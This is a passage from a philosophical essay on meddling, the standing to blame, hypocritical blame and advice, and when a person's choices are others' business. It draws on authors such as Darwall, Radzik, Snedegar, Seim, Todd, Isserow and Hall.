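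According to Piovarchy, people who blame someone make a demand, which imposes an obligation only if they have the authority to make it. Hypocrites lack that authority because they do not accept that others may make similar demands of them. For example, Caligula wants Nero to answer to him for governing badly but will not answer to anyone for doing the same. Darwall thinks that people who hold others to account must accept that others can do the same to them, so he can hardly grant Caligula the authority to blame Nero.

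This is a form of the invalidation model, so Herstein's example of the smoking parents counts against it too.

Piovarchy's *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling* has since offered an explanation that does not depend on any theory of standing. It argues that people who blame others show that they are committed to a norm and willing to enforce it. Others can usually believe them because blaming carries risks, such as retaliation or the loss of a useful partnership. Hypocrites give the same signal without the commitment, and if nobody challenged them, people would find it harder to tell whom to trust. This explains why a reformed thief may condemn theft, but someone who has ﻿not stolen only because he lacked the opportunity may not.

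Neither explanation covers meddlers, since the neighbour may be entirely committed to prudence and happy for the whole street to criticise his own spending.

### A person's own good

Much of what people tell each other to do is not a moral obligation. Darwall points out that someone can advise a patient to take her medicine, and even say "trust me", without claiming any authority to demand it. The patient's reason to take it is that it would do her good. Hall uses Darwall's distinction in *The Impossibility of Hypocritical Advice* to separate an adviser's authority, which rests on knowing the facts, from the authority to make demands. A client who doubts a dietitian can get a second opinion, but a student who denies that a teacher may set her an essay is disputing the teacher's right to demand it.

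If the man with the pension savings were single and nobody else depended on the money, putting it into the restaurant would be foolish but would wrong no one. His sister, the neighbour, the accountant and the cousin could all point out reasons against it, but on Darwall's theory none of them could demand that he keep his savings where they are. Darwall says a person is morally at liberty to do whatever others have no authority to demand that he not do. Prudence would then be like logic, in that he could make a bad mistake without having to answer to anyone for it.

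In fact he has a wife who will have to live on the money too. If he owes it to her not to risk the money, she can demand that he leave it alone, or release him by agreeing to the plan. When the neighbour calls him selfish, the neighbour is blaming him for wronging his wife, so the dispute between Darwall and Radzik applies to that remark. If she has freely agreed to the plan, the charge of selfishness probably fails anyway.

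The theory would apply to more conduct if people had moral duties to themselves. Kant thought morality requires people to work at perfecting themselves. If squandering one's savings violated such a duty, the whole moral community would have the authority to demand prudence, and Radzik's objection would be at its strongest. She observes that people normally shield personal virtues and vices from general interference, even though these are moral matters.

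Radzik discusses Mill's view that people may avoid a rash man's company and warn others about him, but may not punish him for being rash. On this view, the sister could later refuse to lend her brother money, since it is hers, but she could not refuse in order to teach him a lesson. Radzik wonders how stable this distinction is, because the man may suffer just as much either way.

Even mild interventions can involve a small claim to authority. In the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, Darwall says that someone who asks a question presupposes some standing to ask it, because he expects the other person to treat his asking as a reason to answer. If the neighbour asks how the restaurant plan is going, he claims at most a reply. If he offers advice and is offended when the man changes the subject, he is claiming a right to be heard as well as pointing out reasons. Darwall's theory helps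 identify what the neighbour is claiming, but not whether he is entitled to it. Snedegar suggests that people have a stronger interest in calling out wrongdoing than in making sure that others decide rationally. If so, an uninvited adviser has a weaker claim to be heard than someone who blames another for wrongdoing.

The theory is much clearer about the man's authority over the people who want to help him. If his sister takes the transfer form and refuses to give it back, he can demand it from her, just as the woman on the bus can demand that the person standing on her foot get off it. His sister would have to answer to him for taking the form, even if she is right about the restaurant.

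## Why is meddling wrong, and who decides what is whose business?

The man can demand the transfer form back because his sister took something that was his. The neighbour only told him some true things and begged him to be careful, so it isn't obvious what was objectionable about how he treated the man. Most philosophers who try to explain this start with privacy.

### Room to decide

People usually think of privacy as control over who knows what about them. The neighbour did not invade anyone's privacy in this sense, because he came by his knowledge innocently. Snedegar therefore relies on what Anita Allen and Linda Radzik call decisional privacy, a person's ability to decide what to do without undue outside pressure or interference. Someone can violate this without learning anything new. For example, a whole office may know that a colleague is getting divorced, but that doesn't entitle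 anyone there to tell her she gave up too soon.

Snedegar argues that mere talk can be interference, even though a reproach doesn't restrain anybody and usually comes after the decision. On this view, people who blame someone generally hope he will act differently next time, and the prospect of blame can put him off acting at all. Jeremy Waldron similarly says that telling a man he should not do something is often a very effective way to stop him. This seems right about the restaurant. If the sister, the neighbour, the accountant and the cousin all kept on at him, the man would find it hard to make up his own mind, even if nobody touched the form.

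Some philosophers defend a "right to do wrong". They think others should not interfere with certain choices, even bad ones, because people become who they are partly by making them. The usual examples are which party to support and which charities to give to. The right is narrow, and it is much less plausible when a choice directly harms someone else.

However, everyone who speaks up adds to the pressure. If privacy were only about keeping people out, the sister would be a worse intruder than the neighbour, because her brother cares more about what she thinks. But people become close partly by letting each other notice and influence things that outsiders should leave alone. According to Snedegar, Radzik argues that a friendship is closer partly because friends have standing to blame us for things an acquaintance should not mention. Having that standing would mean less if anybody could reproach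 anybody about anything.

*Justifying Standing to Give Reasons* (2020) develops Herstein's suggestion that deflection protects values like these into a fuller argument. The values, which include independence and equal respect, support a duty not to intervene. When someone breaches that duty, they also support letting the hearer disregard the intervention. This does not follow automatically from the duty, since a person can have a complaint about how he came by a good reason without being free to ignore it. But if hearers had to give full weight to every intrusive plea, meddlers would often get what they wanted, and the duty would give hearers little protection.

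### Rules that belong to a relationship

The philosopher Maria Seim gives the example of Mary, who is on the bus telling her close friend Paul about an affair she is having. A stranger in the seat behind joins in and says she ought to be ashamed of herself. Seim thinks it is not the stranger's business to blame Mary, though Mary's partner may.

Seim's explanation depends on the kind of rule that Mary broke. Some moral rules apply between all people, whatever they think of each other. Others exist only within a relationship and come from what its members intend and expect of one another. If Jane's marriage ends and her friend Sam never calls to ask how she is, he lets her down as a friend, but a passenger sitting next to her on the tram doesn't let her down by not asking. The members of a relationship can also change its rules. One couple may trade insults as a game they both enjoy, though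 the same words would be cruel between another couple.

Seim concludes that only the people to whom such a rule applies have the standing to enforce it. Couples and friends work out what they owe each other partly by holding each other to account, and an outsider who does this for them interferes with their freedom to shape the relationship. No couple made the rule against killing, and it applies to everyone, so on her view anyone may condemn a murderer. Standing depends on how widely the rule applies, not on how badly someone broke it. Mary's affair may cause far more misery than the theft of a bicycle, but a stranger may condemn the thief and not Mary.

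Paul is a problem for this view because he isn't Mary's partner either, so he seems to have no more standing than the stranger. Seim considers accepting this, since a friend who confides in someone may need support rather than blame. But she finds it more convincing to say that the rules of one relationship can carry over to others that overlap with it, or that friends expect each other to speak up about bad behaviour. The second suggestion is better, because if rules carried over whenever people had a friend in common, it would be hard to say where they stopped. The expectation that friends will be frank is familiar, and the sister could appeal to something like it if she and her brother have always told each other hard truths.

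Sorting wrongs by the kind of rule they break is also harder than Seim suggests. Someone who promises to visit her brother on his birthday and then doesn't bother has let him down as a sister. She has also broken a promise, and the rule against that applies to everyone. Most people would still think a stranger should keep quiet about it. So even when a rule applies to everyone, there must sometimes be another reason for outsiders not to enforce it.

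### The victim's priority

Snedegar describes a Thanksgiving dinner at which a guest's sister and her husband argue about their daughter. The guest keeps in touch with the family but is not very close to them. As the argument escalates, the husband is a little unfair, dismisses his wife's concerns and speaks to her unkindly, though he is not aggressive or demeaning. Snedegar expects readers to disagree about whether the guest would be meddling if he told the husband off. The couple are arguing in front of everyone and the wife is the guest's sister, but how they treat each other is in an important sense between the two of them.

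The husband might tell the guest to stay out of it, but the wife might too, for a different reason. Radzik argues that a bystander should not sanction a wrongdoer if this would interfere with the victim's efforts to find vindication. By answering her husband herself, the wife can show that she stands up for herself. If the guest answers him first, the husband has to explain himself to the guest, and may come to think that he must make peace with the guest before he makes peace with his wife. People who wrong others often treat them as if they didn't matter, and a rescuer who pushes the victim aside treats her that way again, even if he means well.

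This gives the victim priority, but other people may still speak up. As Yaure points out, a third party who has no claim to an apology may still demand that the wrongdoer apologise to the victim. The philosopher Maura Priest distinguishes between blaming someone on the victim's behalf and thinking badly of him for what he did. Blaming him on the victim's behalf normally requires her consent, and it can be disrespectful to continue after she has forgiven him, though thinking badly of him may still be appropriate. This distinction helps explain why the neighbour's charge of selfishness is irritating, since he is taking up the wife's complaint without her having asked him to.

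In *The Moral Ambiguity of Public Prosecution*, Mendlow observes that crimes such as theft and assault are first of all wrongs against individuals, yet the American legal system does not let victims start a prosecution or intervene in one. The state claims that only it has standing to call the offender to account. Mendlow thinks this is probably justified on balance, but he finds it morally ambiguous because the system treats prosecution as a counterpart of ordinary blame, in which the people most directly wronged have priority.

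The victim's priority can't fully explain why meddling is wrong. If the man with the pension savings were single and would harm only himself, nobody would have a prior claim to reproach him, but he could still tell the neighbour to mind his own business.

### Boundaries nobody has drawn yet

Herstein thinks that every matter already is or isn't a given person's business, even if this can be hard to find out. Snedegar thinks that there is often no fact yet about whether a matter is someone's business.

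He borrows an example from the philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl. Nguyen and his spouse call each other by strange pet names, and they have a silly dance for times when either feels low. According to Nguyen and Strohl, there is no answer to whether the couple's friends may use the names or copy the dance until the couple decide where the boundary should be. Their friends then have to respect that boundary.

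Snedegar argues that much of what we call meddling is like this. Rules against meddling protect people's freedom to run their own lives, express who they are and work out with others what their relationships will be like. These values firmly settle some questions. For example, other people may not read someone's medical records or listen in on her phone calls, even if she has never told them not to. Other questions remain open, because many different sets of rules would protect the same values reasonably well, and customs vary a good deal from place to place. Snedegar thinks the values themselves favour leaving many of these questions to the people whose privacy is at stake, since someone who had to live by a complete set of ready-made rules about his private life would have less control over it.

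If this is right, people who say "mind your own business" may be pointing out that someone has broken an existing rule, or they may be making a new one. Suppose one parent drinks too much one evening and leaves the other to cope with a restless newborn all night. Their friends could reproach the drinker. The couple may reasonably decide that this is between the two of them, or they may not mind their friends getting involved. If they tell a friend to keep out of it, he may not have broken any rule by speaking, but he would break one by going on. A charge of hypocrisy can't work like this, because deciding that a critic is a hypocrite doesn't make him one.

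One could object that the rules were complete all along and that people merely waive the ones they don't want. This naturally describes a couple who publish their love letters, which nobody should otherwise read. Snedegar accepts it for the letters, but he doubts there was ever a general rule against using other couples' pet names that Nguyen and his spouse could waive or insist on. He seems right about the pet names, though little depends on it, because on either view the couple decide whether others may use them. The main difference is that if there was already a rule, a friend who used one of the names before anybody had said anything owes the couple an apology.

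People in close relationships often have to negotiate these boundaries. Suppose the Thanksgiving guest is close to his sister after all. He has taken her side against her husband for years, and she used to be grateful. Lately she has begun to feel that he is inserting himself into her marriage, so she tells him it is none of his business. He might reply that he is making it his business. That reply would be strange if they were arguing about an existing fact, but it makes sense as a stubborn move in a negotiation. Snedegar suspects that many family quarrels are partly negotiations of this kind, although the people involved often don't notice because each talks as if the rules were already on their side.

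The man and his sister may be in a similar position. They have never discussed money, and he would like to keep it that way. She may feel that they should start, now that he is sixty and about to risk his pension. They can disagree about this without either being mistaken about a rule. A person does not usually have to justify a boundary around his own life, any more than someone who dislikes hugs has to explain why. The sister therefore has to give him a good reason to change his mind, and the danger to his pension may well be one.

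A critic who breaks no rule may therefore still have to accept that the other person may dismiss his criticism. Snedegar thinks people should often take that risk, because blame is an important way of standing up for oneself and others. He says less about how the negotiations end. He suggests that the rules may remain in flux until the parties agree, and he admits that it can be unclear who the parties are.

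### Murderers, abusers and people who excuse themselves

If people may draw their own boundaries, wrongdoers will be tempted to draw them around whatever they have done wrong. Snedegar accepts that this is sometimes permissible. In an example he takes from Radzik, Ben's mother has cancer and has to make long, stressful drives into the city for treatment. Ben has time to drive her, but city driving makes him anxious and he prefers to be at home, so he doesn't offer. Radzik thinks that Ben's wife has standing to blame him and that Andy, a friendly neighbour, does not. Snedegar thinks she is probably right about many versions of the case, but that Andy's standing partly depends on Ben. Ben might regard his own selfishness as something Andy may comment on, or he might treat his dealings with his mother as the business of his immediate family only, though he cannot decide that they are none of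 his mother's business.

Snedegar's reason is that people do not lose all their privacy by doing something wrong. This is plausible, but Ben has an obvious motive for excluding anyone who might blame him. Snedegar answers that the power to draw boundaries has limits and that wrongdoers who ignore them are abusing it. He doesn't offer a test for finding the limits, and he says he has nothing very systematic to offer when a wrongdoer's wish for privacy conflicts with the victim's priority. In some cases the answer seems clear. If the wife at Thanksgiving wants the guest's support and her husband wants him to stay out, the husband can hardly appeal to the privacy of the marriage against her, since it is her marriage too.

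Murder is well beyond any such limit. The case for letting people make wrong choices in peace covers choices that express who they are and do little direct harm to others, so it plainly doesn't cover murder. The victim's priority gives no one a reason to hold back either, since she can no longer answer for herself. Seim reaches the same verdict because the rule against murder applies to everyone. The difference between the two explanations matters for lesser wrongs. If severity counts, as it does on Radzik's list of considerations, a wrong within a marriage can become a stranger's business by being bad enough. On Seim's view, it becomes the stranger's business only if it breaks a rule that applies outside the marriage. The two views will usually agree about violence, which is serious and breaks a rule that applies to everyone.

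Violence at home is also where appeals to privacy have done the most damage. Feminist writers such as Catharine MacKinnon have criticised the division between public and private life for protecting abusers, because it discourages outsiders from intervening where the abuse happens. The same problem appears in the literature on meddling. The philosopher Angela Smith described a husband at a party who keeps interrupting his wife and ridiculing what she says, and suggested that a stranger who reproached him would be meddling. Snedegar made the husband in his own example milder because many people find Smith's example unconvincing, given how blatantly sexist the man is.

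Snedegar agrees with much of the feminist criticism. He says a rule that protects domestic abusers from criticism puts the boundary in the wrong place, even if a whole society accepts it. He adds that when a wrong is part of a wider injustice, other people who suffer from that injustice may have special standing to object. Other women at Smith's party, for example, could perhaps reproach the husband even though he did not insult them personally. His account needs this concession because otherwise a couple, or a husband who dominates his wife, could make almost anything private by saying so.

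It is harder to know what to do when the victim wants people to keep out. An abused wife may tell her friends to leave her husband alone because of the hold he has over her, or because she has come to believe that wives should put up with abuse. Snedegar thinks she is wrong to shield him, though often not to blame for it. One could add that victims have priority partly so that they can regain their self-respect, and that her friends would not help her regain it by obeying her. But this argument is easy to misuse, since anyone who wants to overrule a victim can say that she doesn't know her own mind. The argument is safest when there is independent evidence of abuse, such as injuries or threats that other people have witnessed.

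Even then, speaking to the husband may not be the best way to help. Amy McKiernan warns that a stranger who calls attention to abuse can make it worse later, when the couple are alone. Seim points out that this worry is about the consequences of blaming the husband, not about whose business the abuse is. The stranger may have every right to confront the husband, but it may still be better to speak to the wife first.

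Victims can also go wrong by inviting too many people to criticize the wrongdoer. Snedegar imagines someone in a restaurant who tells a stranger at the next table about their partner's minor failing and invites the stranger to join in the criticism. The partner could fairly object to both of them.

### Between the busybody and the coward

Bystanders often have to decide what to do without knowing what is going on. In *Uncertainty in Everyday Life* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2014), Radzik describes two such situations. In one, a couple are shouting at each other on the other side of an apartment wall. In the other, a woman at an office party is getting yet another drink while a man who has never taken much notice of her is being attentive. The argument may end in hugs and the flirtation in romance, but either could end in violence.

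Radzik argues against a policy of always stepping in. Taken one at a time, such cases seem to support the policy, since preventing violence matters more than sparing people some embarrassment. But if everyone followed it, it would change what counts as private, and people could no longer quarrel, drink or flirt without others checking on them. The bystander can't simply find out more first either, because pressing an ear to the wall or asking the bartender how much the woman has had is already nosy.

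Radzik responds to this problem by pointing out that people can intervene more or less intrusively. The bystander can turn the television down far enough to hear whether the row becomes violent, but not so far that he can make out the words. At the party, he can offer the woman a ride home instead of telling the man to back off. That helps keep her safe without requiring him to decide what sort of man her admirer is. If the man leads her half-conscious into a dark office, a tactful offer like this is no longer enough.

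Choosing well among these options takes judgement. The virtue of minding one's own business, as Radzik describes it, lies between two opposite faults, like the virtues in Aristotle's ethics. People who intervene too much tend to be moralistic. They treat bad manners as moral failings, expect others to meet standards that hardly anybody meets, and infer a bad character from a single lapse. Some are also officious, offering help nobody wants or needs. Others are impertinent and behave as if they were closer to someone than they are. The neighbour may have been impertinent when he begged the man, as a sister might, not to risk his savings.

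People who intervene too little have different faults. Some hardly care about right and wrong. Complacent people care, but too readily assume that all is well. Cowards fear the wrongdoer's anger, or being told to mind their own business. These faults are common. Research by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley suggests that bystanders often do nothing even when they could easily help someone in danger at no risk to themselves.

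Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *A Duty Not to Remain Silent* (2023) that silence can be a failure of standing, because people suitably involved in a matter may have a duty to blame the wrongdoer, at least if someone asks them to. If the man's wife asked his sister to tell him how selfish he was being, the sister might not be entitled to answer that it was none of her business.

The virtue Radzik describes differs slightly from tolerance, which people need when they disagree about what is right. The neighbour can mind his own business even if the man agrees that he is being reckless. A person with this virtue may keep quiet, but she may also decide not to form an opinion, or turn her attention elsewhere, as she would look away from someone who was accidentally naked. Radzik's reasons for such restraint concern the observer as much as the person observed. It is hard to know other people's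 motives, and people tend to judge themselves more gently than others and easily come to enjoy feeling superior. A neighbour who gave advice mainly for the pleasure of being right would be at fault even if the man was glad to have it.

But the virtue can't replace the other explanations, because a person can't know when and how far to intervene without some idea of what privacy, intimacy and the victim's priority require. The virtue helps most when those considerations leave the answer open. The neighbour can't be sure whether the man would welcome a warning, so he could mention that two restaurants have closed at that address and see whether the man wants to talk about it.

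## Does failing to follow one's own advice remove the standing to give it?

In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Todd (2019) imagines that Ian keeps interrupting his partner, Ira, and that two friends, Julius and Keegan, notice. Todd supposes that Ian could properly tell either friend to mind his own business. But Keegan interrupts his own partner in the same way, and Julius doesn't, so Ian can also ask Keegan, "Who are you to blame me for this anyway?" In Todd's terms, both friends lack standing with Ian, but only Keegan lacks standing with morality.

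The difference remains even if both friends keep quiet. Julius may still feel indignant on Ira's behalf, and it would be a little worrying if he didn't. Todd thinks Keegan isn't entitled even to feel indignant. A sceptic might say that Keegan's indignation is fine, but that he should feel some towards himself as well. Todd replies with the example of a colleague who never answers emails on time and never reproaches himself for it. This is annoying, but it is worse when he also complains about someone else's late reply.

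The man with the pension savings can tell the neighbour to mind his own business, as Ian can tell Julius. His cousin, who lost nearly all his own savings in a friend's bar, is more like Keegan. Whether "you did the same" counts against the cousin's advice depends on what is wrong with hypocritical blame, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Making an exception of oneself

R. Jay Wallace thinks hypocrites violate the equal standing of persons. Everyone has an interest in being spared blame. Someone who condemns other people's lies but never examines his own treats his interest as more important than theirs. Wallace therefore holds that people who blame others commit themselves to scrutinising their own conduct.

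Todd objects that people can blame hypocritically when no one else's interests are at stake, as when they blame in private or while watching television. A cruel man who fumes at King Joffrey, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, owes nothing to a fictional character. Todd also doubts that the commitment to self-scrutiny can explain what is wrong with hypocritical blame. If it only strengthens a general duty to examine oneself from time to time, a hypocrite may already have done enough. If it requires fresh self-examination on every occasion, too many people will fail to meet it. A reliable person whose friend fails to collect her from the airport can surely be angry without first reviewing her own record.

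Fritz and Miller also appeal to equality in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, but they look only at the blamer's dispositions. They define a hypocrite as someone who has broken a norm and is disposed, without good reason, to blame others but not herself for breaking it. They argue that she rejects the equality on which her right to blame rests, and so forfeits that right. This argument depends on the general principle that people who reject the basis of a right lose that right unless it is inalienable. For example, a son who disowns his family can't come back years later and claim an inheritance on the grounds that he is their son.

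On this account, people who fail and know it can keep their standing to blame others. A woman who keeps lying out of weakness of will, and feels awful every time, may still blame other liars, because she treats herself no better than she treats them.

It is much harsher on people who treat others unequally. Todd imagines terrorists who have attacked Paris accusing their critics of barely noticing a similar attack in Turkey. The accusation may be fair, but it doesn't oblige the critics to stop condemning the attack on Paris. In a milder example, a man complains to Ellie about her late emails but never to Suilin about hers. Ellie's grievance is that he doesn't also use his right to blame Suilin. That grievance would make no sense if he had lost the right.

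Fritz and Miller accept that this kind of unfairness takes away a person's standing, and they compare it to a mother scolding only one of two equally guilty sons. She is certainly unfair, but it is hard to believe that the son she scolds may therefore ignore her, so Todd's position seems stronger.

### Not caring enough about the norm

In 2019, Todd himself held that people have standing to blame a wrongdoer if and only if they are committed to the values the wrongdoer violated. Commitment requires at least endorsing those values and having some motivation to act on them. He describes three shopkeepers who are furious that someone has been shoplifting from them. Simon shoplifts himself. Sebastian has set out to do it several times, but his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel would like to, but he has no car and there is nothing worth robbing within walking distance. Todd thinks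 none of them is entitled to his fury, because only luck separates them. Luck may determine who becomes Ian's friend, and so who has standing with Ian, but Todd doubts that it can determine how anyone stands with morality.

The same idea explains why people usually lack the standing to blame others for wrongs they were involved in themselves. Suppose two commanders in a Nazi death camp each order a guard to sound the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Steffen wants the prisoners caught. Jonas secretly opposes the regime and has picked the guard he thinks most likely to disobey. The guard sounds the alarm and the prisoners die. Both commanders gave the order, but only Jonas has the standing to blame the guard for obeying. Todd concludes that involvement in a wrong matters only as evidence of what someone cares about.

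Fritz and Miller (2021), in *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing*, grant that views of this kind cover many sorts of hypocrite, but they see no deep explanation of why a lack of commitment should remove anyone's standing. Todd had already conceded this and suggested that the link between commitment and standing may simply be a fundamental moral fact. That could be true, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that standing exists.

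### People who would have done the same

Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, agrees that hypocrites lack commitment but argues that they lose their standing only if this lack has actually shown itself. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a German moves to Argentina on business in 1930 and leads a harmless life there, but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. Isserow thinks he has the standing to blame those who stayed and became officers.

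Her main reason is that otherwise hardly anyone could. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. If most of us would do dreadful things under enough pressure, and this removed our standing to blame others, we couldn't blame even the worst wrongdoers. Smaller wrongs raise the same problem. Suppose Adam finds out that his wife has had an affair. He has turned down a chance to have one himself and has never even fantasised about it. A visitor who can see into other possible worlds tells him that he would have given in to a temptation like hers. Adam might become a little more forgiving, but it would be strange if he lost the right to be angry.

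A person's intentions or desires can show a lack of commitment even if they never act on them. Isserow imagines two schoolgirls, Molly and Naomi, who each resolve to humiliate a boy if he asks her to the prom. He happens to ask Molly first, and she humiliates him. Naomi can't blame Molly for her cruelty, because Naomi had the same intention. By this test Sebastian has no standing to blame the shoplifter, and Samuel probably has none either, because he wants to steal and regrets that he can't. But a shopkeeper who has never considered stealing keeps his standing, whatever he would do if tempted.

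This makes standing partly a matter of luck, as Isserow admits. That drawback seems acceptable, because people can examine what they have done and planned, but few have any idea how they would behave in a dictatorship.

### Being better than the person criticised

Todd (2024), in *Let's See You Do Better*, proposes a simpler rule for all criticism of people, moral or not. One may criticise a person by some standard only if one is better than that person by that standard. Suppose Dan walks into an art class and makes fun of the dragon Lucy has drawn, and she says, "Let's see you do better." If his own dragon turns out just as badly, he has to take the remark back. Drawing a bad dragon isn't immoral, so the problem isn't hypocrisy in the usual sense. Since blame is a kind of criticism, the rule also implies that a thief may not blame another thief for stealing.

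The obvious objection is that people criticise professionals all the time without being able to do their jobs. Charlie, a teacher, tells his friend Pavel, a professional kitchen fitter, that the doors Pavel has just hung aren't straight. It would be absurd for Pavel to answer that Charlie would have done worse. Todd replies that Charlie's real criticism is that Pavel is passing off poor work as professional, which Charlie doesn't do. The reply is ingenious, but it makes the rule rather hard to test, because one can often redescribe a criticism until the critic satisfies the rule.

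An example from Isserow raises the same difficulty, though she used it against a different view, that blaming people means claiming to be morally superior to them. Cara does far more for the environment than Carl, but one day she throws a cigarette butt out of a car window. Carl can blame her while admitting that she is the better environmentalist. Todd could say that Carl is better at not littering, and that this is the standard that counts. Much would then depend on how narrowly one describes the standard.

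The rule is also stricter than Fritz and Miller's account toward people who admit their own fault. Suppose two vegetarians give in on the same day and order meat. Todd would let one of them say calmly that they are both to blame, but not rage at the other as a contemptible animal killer, however angry she is with herself. That seems right about the rage. But to reconcile the rule with his earlier view, Todd has to suppose that normal adults who are genuinely committed to a moral requirement will comply with it. Fritz and Miller had already described a mother, Nina, who cares deeply about not losing her temper with her child. She exercises and meditates to keep her stress down, but she snaps one evening after a great deal has gone wrong. Her single lapse hardly shows that she was never committed.

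### Losing moral authority

Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, start from the people others turn to for moral guidance, such as priests, politicians, a wise grandparent or a friend who knows about recycling. These people help to settle borderline cases, and their disapproval carries more weight than most people's. They often gain this authority just by moralising, because others assume that they practise what they preach. Others esteem them in advance and expect their later behaviour to justify it. On this view, a hypocrite is someone whose conduct and judgements clash in a way that undermines any claim to moral authority.

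An animal rights campaigner who secretly eats bacon may be right about the meat industry, but she lacks the standing to condemn people who go to a steak house. They may also wonder whether they can trust her about which products are cruelty-free.

One could object that hypocrisy causes people to lose authority, so it can't consist in that loss. Isserow and Klein reply that some acts undermine authority by themselves, whether or not anyone finds out, such as a priest breaking the seal of confession. This is a fair answer, but the view fits people who preach better than people who are only silently angry. Keegan, for example, is silently indignant at Ian but isn't claiming to be an authority on anything.

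The account's strength is that it applies to more than blame. Isserow and Klein consider Wallace's silence on hypocritical advice a serious gap. Hall argues that there is no gap, because hypocritical advice doesn't exist.

### "Don't start"

Hall argues that hypocrisy destroys only the authority to make demands, which people need to blame someone. Advisers just need to know what they are talking about. Someone who has smoked for thirty years may be in no position to blame another smoker. But he knows better than most people what smoking does, and Hall thinks his advice may deserve more credence than that of a doctor who has never smoked. Wallace similarly observes that such advisers can freely admit they have failed to follow their own advice, and can offer their regret as one more reason to take it.

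Many people do call it hypocrisy when someone gives advice they haven't followed themselves. Hall cites a 2013 study by Alicke and colleagues in which 56.8% of respondents called a father hypocritical for telling his 17-year-old son not to drink or smoke pot, when the father had done both at that age. Hall explains this by saying that the father's words could be either guidance or a demand, and that people who hear a demand object to it as they would to hypocritical blame. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the percentage alone what the respondents had in mind.

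Hall also considers a dietitian who recommends salad but has a burger wrapper in the office bin. Hall argues that the wrapper matters only if it suggests that the dietitian doesn't really know why salad is better, though a client might think that a reason not good enough for the dietitian isn't good enough for anyone else. If the dietitian doesn't know, they are just an unreliable adviser, and calling them a hypocrite adds nothing. Blame is different because people who are still learning a moral norm may blame others for breaking it, as part of how they learn, while a hypocrite may understand the norm perfectly and still lack the standing to blame. So hypocrisy undermines blame in a way that ignorance doesn't, but it undermines advice only when it is a sign of ignorance.

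The smoker's "don't start" can mean several things. If he means that cigarettes are very hard to give up, his own failure to stop is evidence that he is right. It would count against him only if he gave different advice, such as that smoking for a year and then quitting does no harm. If he is begging a young woman not to smoke, for his sake, he is making a request as well as informing her, and she may deflect it as the daughter of Herstein's smoking parents may. If he tells her that only selfish people smoke, he is blaming her, and he cannot answer her if she replies "you too".

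Hall is therefore right that the smoker's habit doesn't justify ignoring what he knows. But advice can still be hypocritical. Isserow and Klein describe a father who hides his smoking from his children and warns them against it because he cares about their health. The warning is sound and his motives are good, but if the children found his cigarettes, they could fairly call him a hypocrite because he had let them believe he followed his own advice. Benjamin Rossi's definition of hypocrisy, which Fritz and Miller quote, allows for such cases because it counts giving advice as one way of communicating commitment to a norm.

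Advice can be hypocritical, but the hearer still has to take its reasons seriously. Hall could answer that the father's pretence was hypocritical but his advice was not. That distinction seems too fine, because the father kept up the pretence by giving the advice.

Advisers can avoid the charge by admitting that they don't follow their own advice. Isserow and Klein note that people who begin with "do as I say and not as I do" cancel the impression that they live up to what they recommend. Todd similarly exempts people who only point out a fault. In a 1940 film about Thomas Edison, Edison says that a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one. He is answering a workman who, when told that a spring was too strong and wouldn't work, said he would like to see Edison make a better one.

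### What the cousin learned

The cousin is in a better position than the father, because the man already knows about the bar. The cousin may also have learned things that no accounts would show, such as how awkward it is to ask a friend for the books, or how easy it is to keep putting in money for fear of seeming disloyal. The man is also about to go into business with a friend, and the accountant may never have thought to warn him about this. But one failed bar is weak evidence about a restaurant's chances, and the accountant has seen dozens. The cousin's experience could even mislead him, if he now suspects everyone who asks a friend for money.

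People who reply "You did the same" are sometimes defending the act rather than attacking the adviser's standing. Todd points out that teenagers who bring up the parties their parents once went to often mean that such parties can't be so bad, since their parents turned out fine. The man can hardly mean this, given what happened to the bar. If he only means that the cousin has no right to talk, his reply gives him no reason to think the restaurant is safe.

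The man has a better reply if the cousin calls him selfish. Suppose the cousin once risked his own family's money without asking them. On Fritz and Miller's account, the cousin may blame the man if he is disposed to blame himself in the same way. On Todd's earlier account, the cousin must be committed to the relevant values now, but he needn't always have been. Todd discusses Paul, who at 25 left his wife and baby to travel the world, then came back and by 45 was a devoted husband and father. Todd thinks Paul may blame a young man who does the same, though he can't claim to find it incomprehensible. Paul can say he knows all the excuses from his own experience and they are nonsense. The cousin could talk to the man in the same way, which would probably work better than outrage.

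However, he must really have changed. If he is prudent only because he has no money left, and would put his next savings into another friend's bar, he is much like Samuel, who refrains from shoplifting only because he has no car. Isserow would agree that such an adviser can't blame the man, since the adviser has acted recklessly before and still doesn't care enough about the people who depend on him. His warning about doing business with friends would still be just as useful.

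The man may not yet trust his cousin's judgement about money, even if the cousin has changed. Todd compares the cousin to a film critic who gives a glowing review to a film that everyone later recognises as a disaster. She can't restore her reputation just by admitting the mistake, because readers will want to see her get a few films right first.

### Having paid for the mistake

People might be more willing to listen to the cousin because he lost so much. *Do as I say, not as I've done* (Effron and Miller, 2015) reports six experiments, a replication and a follow-up study on people who advise others against a misdeed they have committed themselves. Observers thought advisers who had suffered for the misdeed had more of a right to give the advice than those who hadn't, and saw them as less hypocritical and self-righteous. Recipients of the advice were also less angry with the advisers who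 had suffered and less inclined to disparage them.

These results concern how people see advisers, so they can't establish who actually has standing. They do suggest that people think one can have more or less of a right to advise, which is hard to reconcile with Hall's view if knowledge is all an adviser needs. Hall could reply that suffering is a rough sign of knowledge, since people who have suffered for a mistake know its consequences. Suffering may also make them seem more sincere. But a driver who drove home drunk and arrived safely can know the risks as well as one who crashed, and most people would probably still rather hear the warning from the one who crashed.

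If the cousin had grown rich from the bar and then advised against the restaurant, the man might well have asked why he shouldn't have the same chance. The advice could have been just as good, because the cousin might have been lucky. The experiments apply only loosely to the cousin, since backing a friend's bar was unwise rather than wrong, unless he wronged his family by doing it. The cousin's losses may give the man a reason to listen more patiently, but they don't make the restaurant more likely to fail.

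## Can advice about a person's own good be meddling?

When a cousin warns a man about going into business with a friend, he is trying to keep the man from losing his money. He isn't demanding anything or blaming anyone. It seems ungrateful to answer such a warning with "mind your own business". John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), wanted people to warn each other in this way more often.

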